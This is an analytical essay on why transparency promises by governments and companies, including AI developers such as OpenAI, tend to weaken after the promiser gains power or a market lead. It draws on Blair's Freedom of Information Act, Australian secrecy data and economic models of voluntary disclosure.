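# Why transparency promises weaken once the promiser gains power or a market lead

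## What is a transparency promise, and how does one weaken?

A transparency promise is a public statement that an actor, such as a government, company or laboratory, will give outsiders specified information, material or access. Tony Blair made one in 1996, when he led Britain's opposition Labour Party. He told a campaign group that a freedom of information law, which gives the public a right to request and receive government records, was "absolutely fundamental" to his party's plans. Labour (1997) repeated the promise in the manifesto on which it won power: "We are pledged to a Freedom of Information Act." Parliament passed the Act in 2000. In his 2010 memoir, Blair called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" over the Act. openDemocracy's *The roots of Blair's hostility to Freedom of Information* sets that passage beside the 1996 speech.

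People tell similar stories about companies that gave away code or data until users depended on them, and about AI developers that pledged in their early years to publish. These stories may reflect a regular pattern, or they may just be the most memorable ones. Finding out requires a precise definition of "weakening", which here means any change that gives outsiders less than the actor promised, regardless of what they had before the promise. By this definition, a promise can weaken even as a country becomes more open. Blair came to regret Britain's freedom of information law, and his government delayed its start for years, but since 2005 the British public has had a legal right to government records that it lacked before.

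### What an actor can promise

Some promises concern information, meaning records, figures and reports. Labour's pledge was one of these. Another came from 16 technology companies, which promised the White House in 2023 and 2024, among other voluntary commitments, to report publicly on what their AI models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests. A company that breaks these commitments faces no legal penalty.

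Other promises concern material that outsiders can use, such as code, data or a model's weights (its trained parameters). When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started as a non-profit laboratory, it announced that its patents "will be shared with the world" and that it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code (OpenAI, 2015). An actor can also promise access, which means letting researchers, auditors or testers examine something it keeps. The companies that made commitments to the White House agreed to external red-teaming, in which outside specialists attack a model to find its faults.

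Access is the easiest of these to withdraw, since it lasts only as long as the host grants it. Nobody can recall a published report or weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the owner can only withhold the next version.

How much a promise binds depends on its wording. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) followed over 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to one action or outcome that a researcher could later show to have happened or not, so "We support fair treatment for all" would not count. Even with that rule, researchers often disagreed about which statements were pledges. Nine researchers together marked 99 pledges in one Canadian manifesto, but on average, two of them had both marked only 74% of the 99. It seems easier to judge whether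 someone did something than whether they promised it. In an earlier draft, Thomson and colleagues report that pairs of researchers agreed 93% of the time on whether a party had kept a given pledge.

OpenAI's founding statement has a sentence in which the clause on patents passes the test but the clause on publishing does not. The publishing clause says only that researchers "will be strongly encouraged" to publish, so a laboratory could encourage everyone, publish nothing and still keep its word.

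In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same vagueness and had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies. They checked these indicators against what each company had itself made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low total doesn't by itself show that a company broke a transparency promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may have kept the other seven without telling anyone, which it was free to do.

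### Six ways to weaken

A promise can lose force in at least six ways:

- *Repeal.* In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government began issuing press releases on who attended Cabinet meetings and what they discussed; by 1929, Worthy (2022), in *Three Harmless Words*, notes, it had dropped the practice.
- *Rewording.* OpenAI's early tax filings included the line "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which the company deleted in 2018, as Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found.
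- *Delay.* Britain's Act passed in November 2000, but the public could not use it until January 2005.
- *Narrower scope.* In April 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without a system card, the report on abilities, risks and safety tests that usually comes with its releases, because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story relayed by AllSides (2025).
- *A form kept while its content thins.* AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, still files a yearly transparency report, but the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions that it disclosed in 2024 were missing in 2025, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.
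- *Plain non-compliance.* Labour's manifesto of October 1974 promised a law that would make public authorities justify withholding information; the party won, governed until 1979 and never passed one, as The Independent's *Blair delays open government* recalls.

These changes differ in how easily an outsider can catch them. Repeal tends to make news. A rewording is harder to catch because someone must have kept the old text, and Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents from their websites. The OpenAI deletion is traceable only because American non-profits must describe their mission every year to the tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for their exemption. Gioino (2026) examined the same filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Thinning content is harder still to spot, because the report still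 appears on schedule and someone has to compare it line by line with last year's.

A change of wording can also widen a promise. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which is a wider promise for a company behind the leaders.

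Delay is also an ambiguous sign of a weakening promise, since officials need time to put their files in order. In Britain, two of the ministers responsible wanted 12 to 18 months, and openDemocracy attributes the longer wait to Blair's personal intervention. Rozenberg (2025), in *Open government*, reports from newly opened government files that preparations were still "patchy" when an official warned Blair that freedom of information was "about to hit". So the extra years do not seem to have been used to prepare.

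### Challengers, incumbents and the claim to test

A challenger is an actor seeking office, users or a technical lead that it does not yet hold. An incumbent holds office, a dominant market position or a technical lead. There are reasons to expect office, market dominance and a technical lead to affect transparency promises differently, even though all three could be called power.

A governing party can rewrite the rules that oblige it to disclose, which a company usually cannot. The main risk it faces from disclosure is embarrassment. It also knows that an election may soon return it to opposition, where it would be the one asking for records, and Worthy notes that some politicians pass information laws with that in mind. A company that dominates a market faces no election. If it has lock-in, meaning that its users would find it hard to leave, their displeasure may not matter much to it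 for years. A technical leader may have few customers and a lead of only months, and publishing would give that lead away. One company can be both an incumbent and a challenger, for example if it has a billion users but a second-rate model.

The thesis, in falsifiable form, is that the same actor discloses less after gaining power than it did before, and more again after losing it.

The second half of the claim, that companies open up again when they fall behind, helps separate the effect of power from a general trend towards secrecy. Suppose all AI developers became more secretive over a decade because their models had become more dangerous. Every company that grew during that decade would fit the first half of the claim, even though power had nothing to do with its secrecy. But that trend would not make a company open up when it fell behind. If companies that lose their lead do open up,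 that is much better evidence that power matters than growing secrecy alone.

A party that expects to return to power may go on thinking like a government while in opposition. In one early example from the 1930s, when Labour was out of office, its senior figure Arthur Henderson opposed reform of the Official Secrets Act because the party "might want to use it" once it governed again, a remark that Worthy takes from an earlier history.

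The claim must also be adapted somewhat for governments, because a party in opposition has no state files to disclose. One can instead compare the party's support for disclosure rules in and out of office, or how successive governments treat similar requests.

### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is a dated promise with a fixed text, so that nobody can later change what the actor is supposed to have said. Labour's 1997 manifesto meets this requirement, while a founder's general reputation for openness does not.

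Showing that a promise has weakened also requires measuring it in the same way before and after the gain in power. Such measurements are rare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100, is one of the few measures of these companies that researchers have repeated, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But between those editions, Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies. They also compiled the evidence themselves for six developers, whereas in 2024 every company had filed its own report. Some of the fall is real, since several companies stopped publishing information they used to publish, but we can't determine how much from the averages alone.

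The test also needs a comparison with actors that did not gain power, because a drop in a successful company's score doesn't by itself show that success caused the drop. In the same index, OpenAI lost 14 points in a year of enormous growth, but Mistral, a much smaller French company, lost 37, and Amazon lost 2.

Researchers have measured promise-keeping best for election pledges. In the draft version of their study of 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues found that parties that won office at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges, and 86% in the United Kingdom. Taken alone, these figures overstate the effect of winning, because some pledges are fulfilled whoever wins. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were also at least partly fulfilled. The study left out governments that lasted less than a year, and its pledges cover taxes, welfare and many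 other subjects. A promise of openness is unusual among them because keeping it makes governing harder. Still, the findings are evidence against the claim that politicians abandon transparency promises because they abandon all promises.

### Three traps

Broken promises are more memorable than kept ones. Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled*, collected over 430,000 statements about political promises from 22 newspapers in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, published between 1979 and 2017. Most concerned promises not yet kept or broken. Among the rest, the papers wrote about broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones, and Britain's *Sun* and *Daily Mirror* did so 3.5 to 4 times as often. Britain's record is roughly six pledges kept for each one broken, so a broken pledge there gets something like 12 to 15 times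 the coverage of a kept one, though this is only a rough guide because the two studies cover different years and pledges. Voters seem to share the bias. In two survey experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, *Asymmetric Accountability* found that broken pledges often weigh more than fulfilled ones when people judge a government. Blair's "nincompoop" is famous for this reason, so a collection of equally famous cases would prove very little.

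An actor could also apply the same standard before and after gaining power and still refuse more often, because incumbents hold more sensitive material and receive more requests. An opposition party has no defence plans to guard, and a small laboratory may have no model that would be useful to an attacker. The volume of requests has a similar effect. US federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 information requests in fiscal 2025 and processed a record 1,635,055, but still ended the year about 72,000 further behind, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. The year before, requests had risen by 25% and the share that agencies granted in full had dropped from 16% to 12%, the lowest on record, according to Brechner's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. That drop could reflect growing secrecy,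 overload or a harder mix of requests.

A government can be partly to blame for its overload, though, because it has a large say in how many people it employs to answer requests. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records a 16% fall in full-time information staff across 25 departments and agencies, while their backlogs grew by 27%.

British figures fluctuate just as much. Requests to government departments rose by 21% in 2025, which *Asking for more* (2026) attributes partly to people using AI to write them. In the first quarter of 2026, requests across all the bodies that the government monitors were 10% lower than a year earlier, and the share of answerable requests granted in full had risen from 28% to 37%, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). The same party was in office throughout, so a similar change in that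 share after an election would be weak evidence that the election caused it.

Testimony from incumbents doesn't solve this problem. Worthy points out in *Why governments think that freedom of information is for nincompoops* that ministers see few requests, and that those few are normally the most awkward. Ministers are therefore badly placed to judge the burden of requests, even though they are sincere about it.

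Finally, promisers that fail leave no record of whether they would have kept their promises. Labour promised an information law in six successive manifestos and lost four of those elections, in 1979, 1983, 1987 and 1992. Before the 1992 election, its home affairs spokesman said that he could send the outline of a bill to the parliamentary draughtsman the day after the vote. He might have done so had Labour won. Similarly, a start-up that promised open code and then folded never had the chance to go back on its promise. Even a careful index loses companies over time. Only six of the ten developers that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored in 2023 were still in it in 2025. The four missing developers included Hugging Face and Stability AI, which had both scored well above the average.

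## Why would openness pay a challenger and cost a leader?

Economic theory suggests that under fairly simple conditions, silence backfires even for actors with something to hide, so nearly everyone discloses. Real governments and companies are much less open, and the conditions they fail to meet help explain which of them stay silent.

### When the public takes silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a careful buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning,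 "at least six" must mean exactly six.

Suppose that at first no seller labels anything. Buyers then pay for an average box, which holds 50 apples, so every seller with more than 50 gains by labelling. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so sellers with 26 to 50 apples start labelling too, and this continues until only the empty box is unlabelled. Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters.

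Grossman's result applies to a monopolist whose customers will never come back, so a dominant position alone doesn't make silence profitable. The result holds only if the audience can check what the actor discloses, as a buyer can by weighing a diamond. In Grossman's example, a patient can't check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world".

The audience must also know that the actor has the information. Back, Carlin and Kazempour credit a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye with showing that "plausible deniability" lets firms withhold bad news without suffering the full penalty. An AI developer can stay silent about a bad safety test result if outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test. This excuse probably works better for a small laboratory than for a leader with a large testing staff, which gives leaders a reason to be more open.

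The result also weakens when the buyer's attention is limited. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. An actor can therefore publish a long report every year and still choose what people see.

### What changes when disclosure has a price

Leaders and challengers differ most on the condition that disclosure must be free. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost to the theory. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) explains that a manager who faces such a cost withholds any news that falls below a threshold. Economists usually have in mind competitors' use of the information, but disclosure cost here also covers its use by critics, courts and attackers.

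A small example, simpler than Verrecchia's model, shows how the threshold works. Let v be the quality of whatever the actor could disclose, such as a model's test results or a ministry's record, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The actor knows v and the public doesn't. Disclosure costs the actor c. The actor gains b from each point in the public's estimate of v, so b is high for a company that must win its users and low for one whose users can't easily leave.

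1. If the actor discloses, the public learns v, and the actor ends up with bv − c.
2. Suppose that actors with v below some threshold t stay silent. Their values lie evenly between 0 and t, so the public's best guess about a silent actor is t/2, and silence is worth bt/2.
3. An actor exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so bt − c = bt/2.
4. Solving for t gives t = 2c/b.

Disclosure is better than silence when v is above t, because the value of disclosure rises with v while the value of silence stays the same. If 2c/b is 100 or more, no actor discloses anything.

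A challenger with c = 10 and b = 1 has a threshold of 20, so it discloses in 80% of cases. A leader has more that rivals would like to copy, and its locked-in users will mostly stay whatever they think of it, so its c is higher and its b is lower. With c = 20 and b = 0.5, its threshold is 80, and it discloses in only 20% of cases. The percentages depend on these illustrative values, but a higher c or a lower b always raises the threshold.

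The formula also shows that lock-in reduces disclosure only when disclosing has a cost. If c is zero, the threshold is zero for any positive b, so even a company with captive users discloses everything. An actor with the leader's cost but the challenger's concern for opinion (c = 20, b = 1) discloses in 60% of cases, as does one with the challenger's cost and the leader's captive users (c = 10, b = 0.5). An actor with both the leader's cost and its captive users (c = 20, b = 0.5) discloses in only 20%.

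Doing better work doesn't make a leader disclose more often if the public already expects that work to be good. If v runs from 50 to 150 for the leader, the threshold rises to 130, and the leader still discloses in only 20% of cases. Greater uncertainty about v would have more effect. If v could be anything from 0 to 200, the threshold would stay at 80, and the leader would disclose in 60% of cases. A leader whose work outsiders find very hard to judge therefore has more reason to disclose, which could offset some of the effect of its higher costs.

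There is a good argument that the leader's c is higher for inventions. Anton and Yao explore why companies rely more on secrecy as an invention becomes more significant. Legal protection is often limited, and disclosure gives imitators knowledge they can use. Disclosure costs may also grow with how much an actor knows that outsiders don't. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) model this case in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*. A technical leader would then lose more by disclosing because it has more private knowledge.

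Measured costs are less dramatic. Liu-Watts inferred them from companies' earnings forecasts and found a positive cost for only about two in ten of the companies that made any forecast. The median cost in that group was about 2% of the previous year's assets, which is a lot of money, but most forecasters seemed to face no cost. An earnings forecast gives a rival much less to copy than source code or a model's weights would, so these estimates probably understate the cost of technology companies' promises.

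A government's embarrassing records count as a low v, not a high c. The cost c includes officials' time and the risk of opponents quoting the worst page of a file that is creditable overall. An opposition party faces little of either because it holds no files.

### Why a promise does not settle the matter

So far the actor has decided case by case whether to disclose. If it promises to disclose everything, it must also publish the results below its threshold. The public guesses correctly on average, so its average opinion is 50 whether the actor discloses everything or only the better results. The promise therefore changes only how often the actor pays c. The challenger pays 10 every time instead of in 80% of cases, so the promise costs it an extra 2 on average. The leader pays 20 every time instead of in 20% of cases, which adds 16 on average. A challenger that became the leader would therefore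 pay eight times as much to keep its promise.

An actor needs a reason to accept even a loss of 2. In the example, the promise doesn't improve the public's average opinion of the actor's work, so it must bring other benefits, such as votes from people who value open government, recruits who want to publish, or users who fear being locked in. These benefits come early, before most of the loss.

Economists call the resulting problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with patents. A government that wants inventions should promise inventors a temporary monopoly. But once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, so a government that always does what is best from then on would cancel the patent.

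In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, a later policy has a direct effect and also influences what people do earlier in anticipation of it. By the time the government chooses the later policy, it can't change those earlier decisions, so it ignores the second effect. It does this however carefully it weighs the future, and they stress that the problem "is not due to myopia". The problem doesn't require bad motives either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observes that it's easy to see why citizens complain about a greedy despot, and that the surprise was to find a problem even in a society of identical households.

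The same logic applies to a laboratory that promises to publish its research. In the laboratory's first year, the promise attracts researchers. Five years later, those researchers have already joined, so the laboratory no longer needs the promise to recruit them, and their work has become valuable to competitors. A founder could make the promise sincerely and later abandon it without having changed character.

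In Kydland and Prescott's theory, people foresee what the government will do. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they know it will pay for dams once the houses exist. Recruits and voters with that much foresight would give little weight to an unenforced promise of openness. The promise can win support only if some of them misjudge the promiser's future incentives or if they see something that will make the promiser keep it.

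Reputation is one possible explanation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) describes a central bank that promises low inflation but gains in the short run by breaking that promise. The paper compares the gain from a breach (the "temptation") with the present value of the trust the bank would lose (the "enforcement"). The bank keeps its promise if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

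The condition for keeping a transparency promise is P + dR ≥ G. G is what the actor saves each period by disclosing only when it suits, and P is any penalty it pays in each period of the breach. R is what its damaged reputation costs it each period, starting one period later, and d is the weight it gives to a pound next period compared with a pound now. Adding up all future periods multiplies P, dR and G by the same factor, 1/(1 − d), which cancels.

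Suppose the loss from a damaged reputation, R, is 5 per period and d is 0.9, so dR is 4.5. The challenger keeps its promise because breaking it would save only 2. The leader would save 16, so it breaks the promise unless it faces a penalty, P, of at least 11.5 per period. A voluntary commitment has no penalty, so P is zero and reputation is the only deterrent. Impatience lowers d, so a party facing an election it may lose, or a company racing a close rival, will be more inclined to break its promise.

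Barro and Gordon also give an example in which the public distrusts the central bank for one period after it breaks a promise. Reputation can then make a promise of low but positive inflation credible, but not the ideal promise of zero inflation. The loss from breaking the zero-inflation promise is as large as the gain, but it comes a period later and so counts for less. This suggests that a narrow transparency promise, which its author gains less by breaking, may outlast a sweeping one.

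An actor can also regret a promise without having gained any power. Darrough points out that a company may gain by committing to a disclosure policy in advance, then wish it could keep the actual figures private once it sees them. In the worked example, a challenger regrets its promise only when its result is below 20, while the leader regrets it for anything below 80, including results that would make it look good. So if withheld material later comes out through a leak or a lawsuit, poor results suggest that the actor was hiding a failure, which challengers do too, while good results suggest that disclosure itself had become too damaging.

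### Reasons to expect more openness from leaders

Leaders may have more reputation to lose. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect future prices above their costs, and cheating would put those profits at risk. A leader with large profits ahead of it has a larger R than a start-up that may not survive the year. In the example, an R of about 18 would be enough to keep the leader honest without any penalty.

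R is unlikely to be that large if lock-in keeps disappointed customers from leaving, so leaders with high profits and customers who can easily leave should be the most likely to keep their promises. The prospect of returning to opposition may give political parties a similar incentive.

Leaders can also afford lawyers, archivists and technical writers, and a report that takes ten people to write is a smaller burden for a company of 10,000 than for one of 50. If the burden of disclosure were mostly paperwork, larger companies should be more open. OpenAI's top score on the White House commitments is some evidence that they are, but scores from a single date can't show whether a company became more or less open after taking the lead.

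Disclosure may even help a leader keep rivals out. Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, analyse an incumbent with private information about demand. Good news would please its investors but attract competitors, and bad news would do the opposite. An incumbent with bad news therefore wants to publish it. Potential entrants then take silence to mean that the market is attractive, so silence doesn't deter them, and when deterring entry matters enough every incumbent discloses. This is another case of unravelling, but here it starts with the incumbents that have the worst news.

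The argument works for information about whether a market is worth entering, but much less well for information that helps a rival enter, such as a design or a training method. Darrough also concedes that the entry model gives deterrence "disproportionate importance", and turns to two companies that are already competing. Whether they would share information depends on how they compete and what they know. Companies that compete by choosing how much to produce would commit in advance to sharing information about their costs but not about demand, while companies that compete on price would do the reverse. It is therefore unsafe to say in general that competition encourages or discourages disclosure.

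A leader may also want rivals to know its plans. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, considers a leader that chooses its output first and can announce it. Announcing gives the leader the usual first-mover advantage, but it also lets the follower infer what the leader knows about demand. The leader then has a reason to produce less so that demand looks weak, and it may end up earning less than the follower.

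Patents provide a large test of these ideas because American applicants can ask the patent office to publish an application before the deadline. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) examined when companies did so across 206,636 successful applications. It separated competition for customers from competition over technology. Apple and Nokia, for example, competed for smartphone buyers, while Apple and Intel did similar research without selling competing products. Companies published sooner in industries with more competition for customers, and later when they faced more competition over technology.

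Companies published slightly more than three months later in industries where market concentration was one standard deviation higher, which fits the idea that market dominance reduces openness. Changes in import tariffs give better evidence of cause and effect. Companies took longer to publish when a tariff rose and sheltered their industry from foreign rivals, and less time when a tariff fell. Competitors' products also became less similar to those of companies that published early, which suggests that early publication deterred rivals from making similar products.

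These companies had chosen to patent, however, so they had some legal protection against copying that a company publishing an unpatented method lacks. Glaeser and Landsman also measured competition in whole industries, not whether a particular company had become a leader. They cite an earlier study in which more competition from imports led companies to issue fewer earnings forecasts. Competition can therefore speed up one kind of disclosure and reduce another, so a test of transparency promises has to track the same kind throughout.

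### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Actors rarely give self-interest as their reason for disclosing less. They cite security, lawsuits, privacy or workload, and each of these concerns can be genuine and can grow with an actor's power.

If security is the reason for secrecy, what a developer withholds should depend on what an attacker could do with the information, regardless of the developer's market position. A follower whose model becomes as dangerous as the leader's should start withholding the same details, and the leader should keep publishing what is useless to attackers. Security doesn't easily explain, for instance, why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy use and carbon emissions. A developer worried only about attackers should also be willing to let trusted outside evaluators privately examine what it won't publish. If it refuses, it probably has some other reason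 for secrecy.

Fear of litigation should lead a company to withhold what a plaintiff could use, such as the sources of its training data, and the secrecy should ease when a court ruling or settlement removes the risk. This secrecy is still partly self-serving, since the company is protecting its own money, and a rich leader is a more attractive target than a poor challenger. But it differs from protecting a lead, because a company that falls behind can still be sued over what it did earlier. Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. Liu-Watts suggests that litigation risk may help explain why some companies seem to face no disclosure cost at all, presumably because silence can get them sued as well.

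Privacy is an easier reason for secrecy to test, because an actor can often remove names or publish totals. A ministry has an obvious privacy reason to withhold individual medical files. But privacy doesn't explain a refusal to say how many patients died if the number is too large to identify anyone.

If officials are slow because they are overworked, they should be as slow with harmless requests as with awkward ones, and they should speed up when they get more staff. If awkward requests wait longer than harmless ones of the same length and difficulty, workload doesn't fully explain the delay.

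The best single test is what happens when an actor loses its lead. In the worked example, a leader that falls behind technically but keeps its captive users goes from disclosing in 20% of cases to 60%, because its c drops back to 10. If its users also become free to leave, it discloses in 80% of cases, as the challenger does. Old lawsuits, private data and a backlog of requests don't disappear when a competitor builds something better, so if they were the reason leaders disclose less, losing the lead would have much less effect on disclosure.

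Security is harder to rule out as a motive for secrecy. Once a rival has published something equally dangerous, withholding one's own version protects nobody, so even a sincerely cautious company might release it. A company's motive is easier to judge when the rival that overtakes it keeps its work closed. The public still can't get the dangerous material, so a company that withheld it for safety should keep withholding it, while one that was protecting its lead has much less reason to.

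The company must also release current work. Zhu, presenting Verrecchia's model, notes that the cost of disclosing a piece of information may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure and could explain why companies delay bad news. An overtaken company that publishes five-year-old code may only be releasing what it would have released anyway. Meta and Alibaba have both reversed course on open weights, meaning model weights that anyone can download, and the timing of each reversal has to be compared with the company's position in the race and what its rivals had already made public.

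## Do governments become more secretive after winning office?

Tony Blair, Barack Obama and Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister since 2022, promised more open government before winning office, and critics later accused all three of secrecy. The accusation is partly right about Blair and Albanese, who tried to narrow the public's right to see government records. It is harder to show that officials refused more requests because of who was governing.

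### Three leaders who promised openness

The Blair government's policy paper *Your Right to Know*, published in December 1997, seven months after the election, proposed generous rules. Officials would normally have had to show "substantial" harm before withholding a record, and ministers would have had no veto. Worthy credits two ministers, David Clark and Lord Irvine, who moved fast while most of their colleagues took little interest. By July 1998 Clark had lost his job and the policy had passed to Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, who had opposed it in committee. Straw's draft bill of 1999 required only "harm", gave officials 40 days to reply, added a veto and let ministers create new exemptions, though it improved on the 1997 paper by covering Parliament and the police. Parliament then cut the reply time to 20 days, restricted the veto to the Cabinet and removed the power to add exemptions.

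Blair was telling Straw to cut the bill back years before anyone could make a request, although he blames his change of heart on journalists, who he says use the Act "as a weapon". Maurice Frankel of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, writing in openDemocracy, has a more convincing explanation. In November 1997, while Clark was finishing his paper, a scandal broke over Bernie Ecclestone, the head of Formula One motor racing. Ecclestone had secretly given Labour £1 million before the election, and afterwards he successfully lobbied Blair to exempt the sport from a planned ban on tobacco advertising. Blair said at the time that the decision came two or three weeks after their meeting. Documents released under the Act in 2008, after he had left office, showed that he had asked a minister to look for an exemption within hours of the meeting. Labour had benefited from the Conservatives'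 scandals while in opposition, but now it had files of its own that its opponents could use.

Once the Act was in force, Blair's government tried to limit it. Officials may refuse a request that costs too much to answer, and a 2006 proposal would have counted the time they spent thinking about a request towards that cost. It would also have limited even a large organisation like the BBC to perhaps one or two requests to each authority per quarter. Gordon Brown rejected the plan after succeeding Blair. Worthy counts roughly one attempt to restrict the Act every 18 months to two years. Only one succeeded, in 2010, when Brown's government exempted the monarch and the heir to the throne from the Act.

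In 2005 central government released everything requested in two-thirds of cases, and the share stayed above 60% for the Act's first four years, according to Civil Service World's *Government full FoI responses fall below 40% for first time*. The prime minister who so regretted the law was in office for part of that period, when full disclosure was more common than in later years.

Obama's case is less clear. Worthy describes him as the "Transparency President" of 2009, who signed orders on openness on his first day and by 2013 had prosecuted more leakers than all his predecessors combined. A president can answer the public's requests for information generously and still punish officials who leak secrets, so the prosecutions don't show that he broke a transparency promise. The number of prosecutions also depends on how often officials leak and how easily investigators can trace the leakers.

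A fairer test would compare how the same agencies treated similar requests before and after Obama took office, because rejection rates vary widely between agencies. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen found in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (2025) that city agencies rejected 15% of requests with a clear outcome filed through the website MuckRock between 2010 and 2024, while the CIA and the National Security Agency rejected well over 60%. Whatever his intentions, a senator who becomes president takes charge of agencies that reject many requests.

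In Australia's 2022 election campaign, Anthony Albanese promised a more open government than Scott Morrison's "cult of secrecy" (The Point, *Major government departments failing own transparency standards, audit finds*, 2026). One measure of openness is how often a government complies with Senate orders to produce documents. Morrison's government complied with 48.7% of orders, and Albanese's complied with 32.8% in its first term (The Guardian, *Albanese government worse than Morrison era at producing documents for public scrutiny*, 2025). Governments often refuse by claiming "public interest immunity", which no independent body checks. Morrison's government made 47 such claims in 1,014 days, and Albanese's made 142 in 1,040 days (Centre for Public Integrity, *Still Shrouded in Secrecy*, 2025).

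The tripling of claims overstates the increase in secrecy, because the Senate also made many more orders for documents. The Centre attributes 61.0% of non-compliance under Morrison and 67.9% under Albanese to immunity claims. If each claim concerned one order, Morrison's government failed to comply fully with about 77 orders and Albanese's with about 209. Combined with the compliance rates, these figures imply roughly 150 orders in total under Morrison and 310 under Albanese. Albanese's government would then have been proportionally more secretive, claiming immunity against 46% of all orders compared with 31% under Morrison, even though it complied with more orders, about 100 compared with 73.

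The Centre concedes that it can't tell how many of the claims were valid. Compliance had also been falling long before Albanese took office. It was 92% in the 1993–96 parliament, and one parliament since then had a lower rate than his.

The public's own requests for information have also become less successful over time. Federal agencies granted 59% of them in full in 2011–12 and 25% in 2023–24, while outright refusals rose from 12% to 23%, according to AAP's *Labor secrecy 'worse than under five-ministry Morrison'*. Labor was also in office at the start of that period, and the conservative Coalition governed for most of it, so neither party is solely responsible. The government pointed out that agencies now count a request as granted in part if they black out irrelevant material. That may explain some of the fall in full grants, but not why refusals nearly doubled.

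Albanese's attempt to change the law is stronger evidence against him. In 2025 his government introduced a bill to charge for requests that don't concern the requester's own records, exempt more Cabinet documents and let officials refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours. The Australia Institute's *The Price of Freedom* notes that the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, had recommended repealing the Cabinet exemption altogether. The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026, as the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) records. In the transcript published by OpenAustralia (2026), Senator Katy Gallagher said that the government, which didn't control the Senate, lacked the votes to pass the bill but "does remain committed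 to it".

American governors elected in 2010 had a more mixed record on openness than the title of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *States of darkness* suggests. Within months, Florida's Rick Scott introduced charges for copies of his emails and closed a website that tracked federal stimulus money, but he also renewed the state's Office of Open Government and launched a website of spending records. Paul LePage of Maine, who had promised stronger access laws, exempted a business advisory council from the existing law, then put the plan on hold when the press objected. John Kasich of Ohio tried to keep cameras out of a budget press conference but also backed down. These are only a few of the 26 new governors, and they were included largely because they had disappointed transparency campaigners. LePage and Kasich both retreated quickly once reporters noticed, which suggests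 that concern for their reputation can make politicians keep a promise when people can easily see them breaking it.

### Why a government would pass an information law

By the end of 2008, 78 countries had passed information laws, even though parties in office may have more to lose from disclosure. Berliner (2012), in *Institutionalizing Transparency*, explains these laws as insurance for ruling parties that may soon lose power. Because an information law also binds the next government, a party that passes one can still see government records and monitor its successors after it leaves office. The law is also harder to abandon than a promise, which makes the party's commitment to openness more believable to voters.

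Suppose a law that provides this insurance will take effect after the next election, which the governing party has a probability p of losing. The law will harm the party by an amount C if it wins and benefit it by B if it loses. The party gains from the law if pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If C and B are equal, the party wants the law only when it is more likely to lose than to win. If C is three times B, its chance of losing must be above 75%. A law that takes effect at once also harms the party for the rest of its current term, so its chance of losing must be higher still.

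Worthy writes that Blair's government chose the 2005 start date partly because it believed it would be out of power by then. It was still in office when the date arrived.

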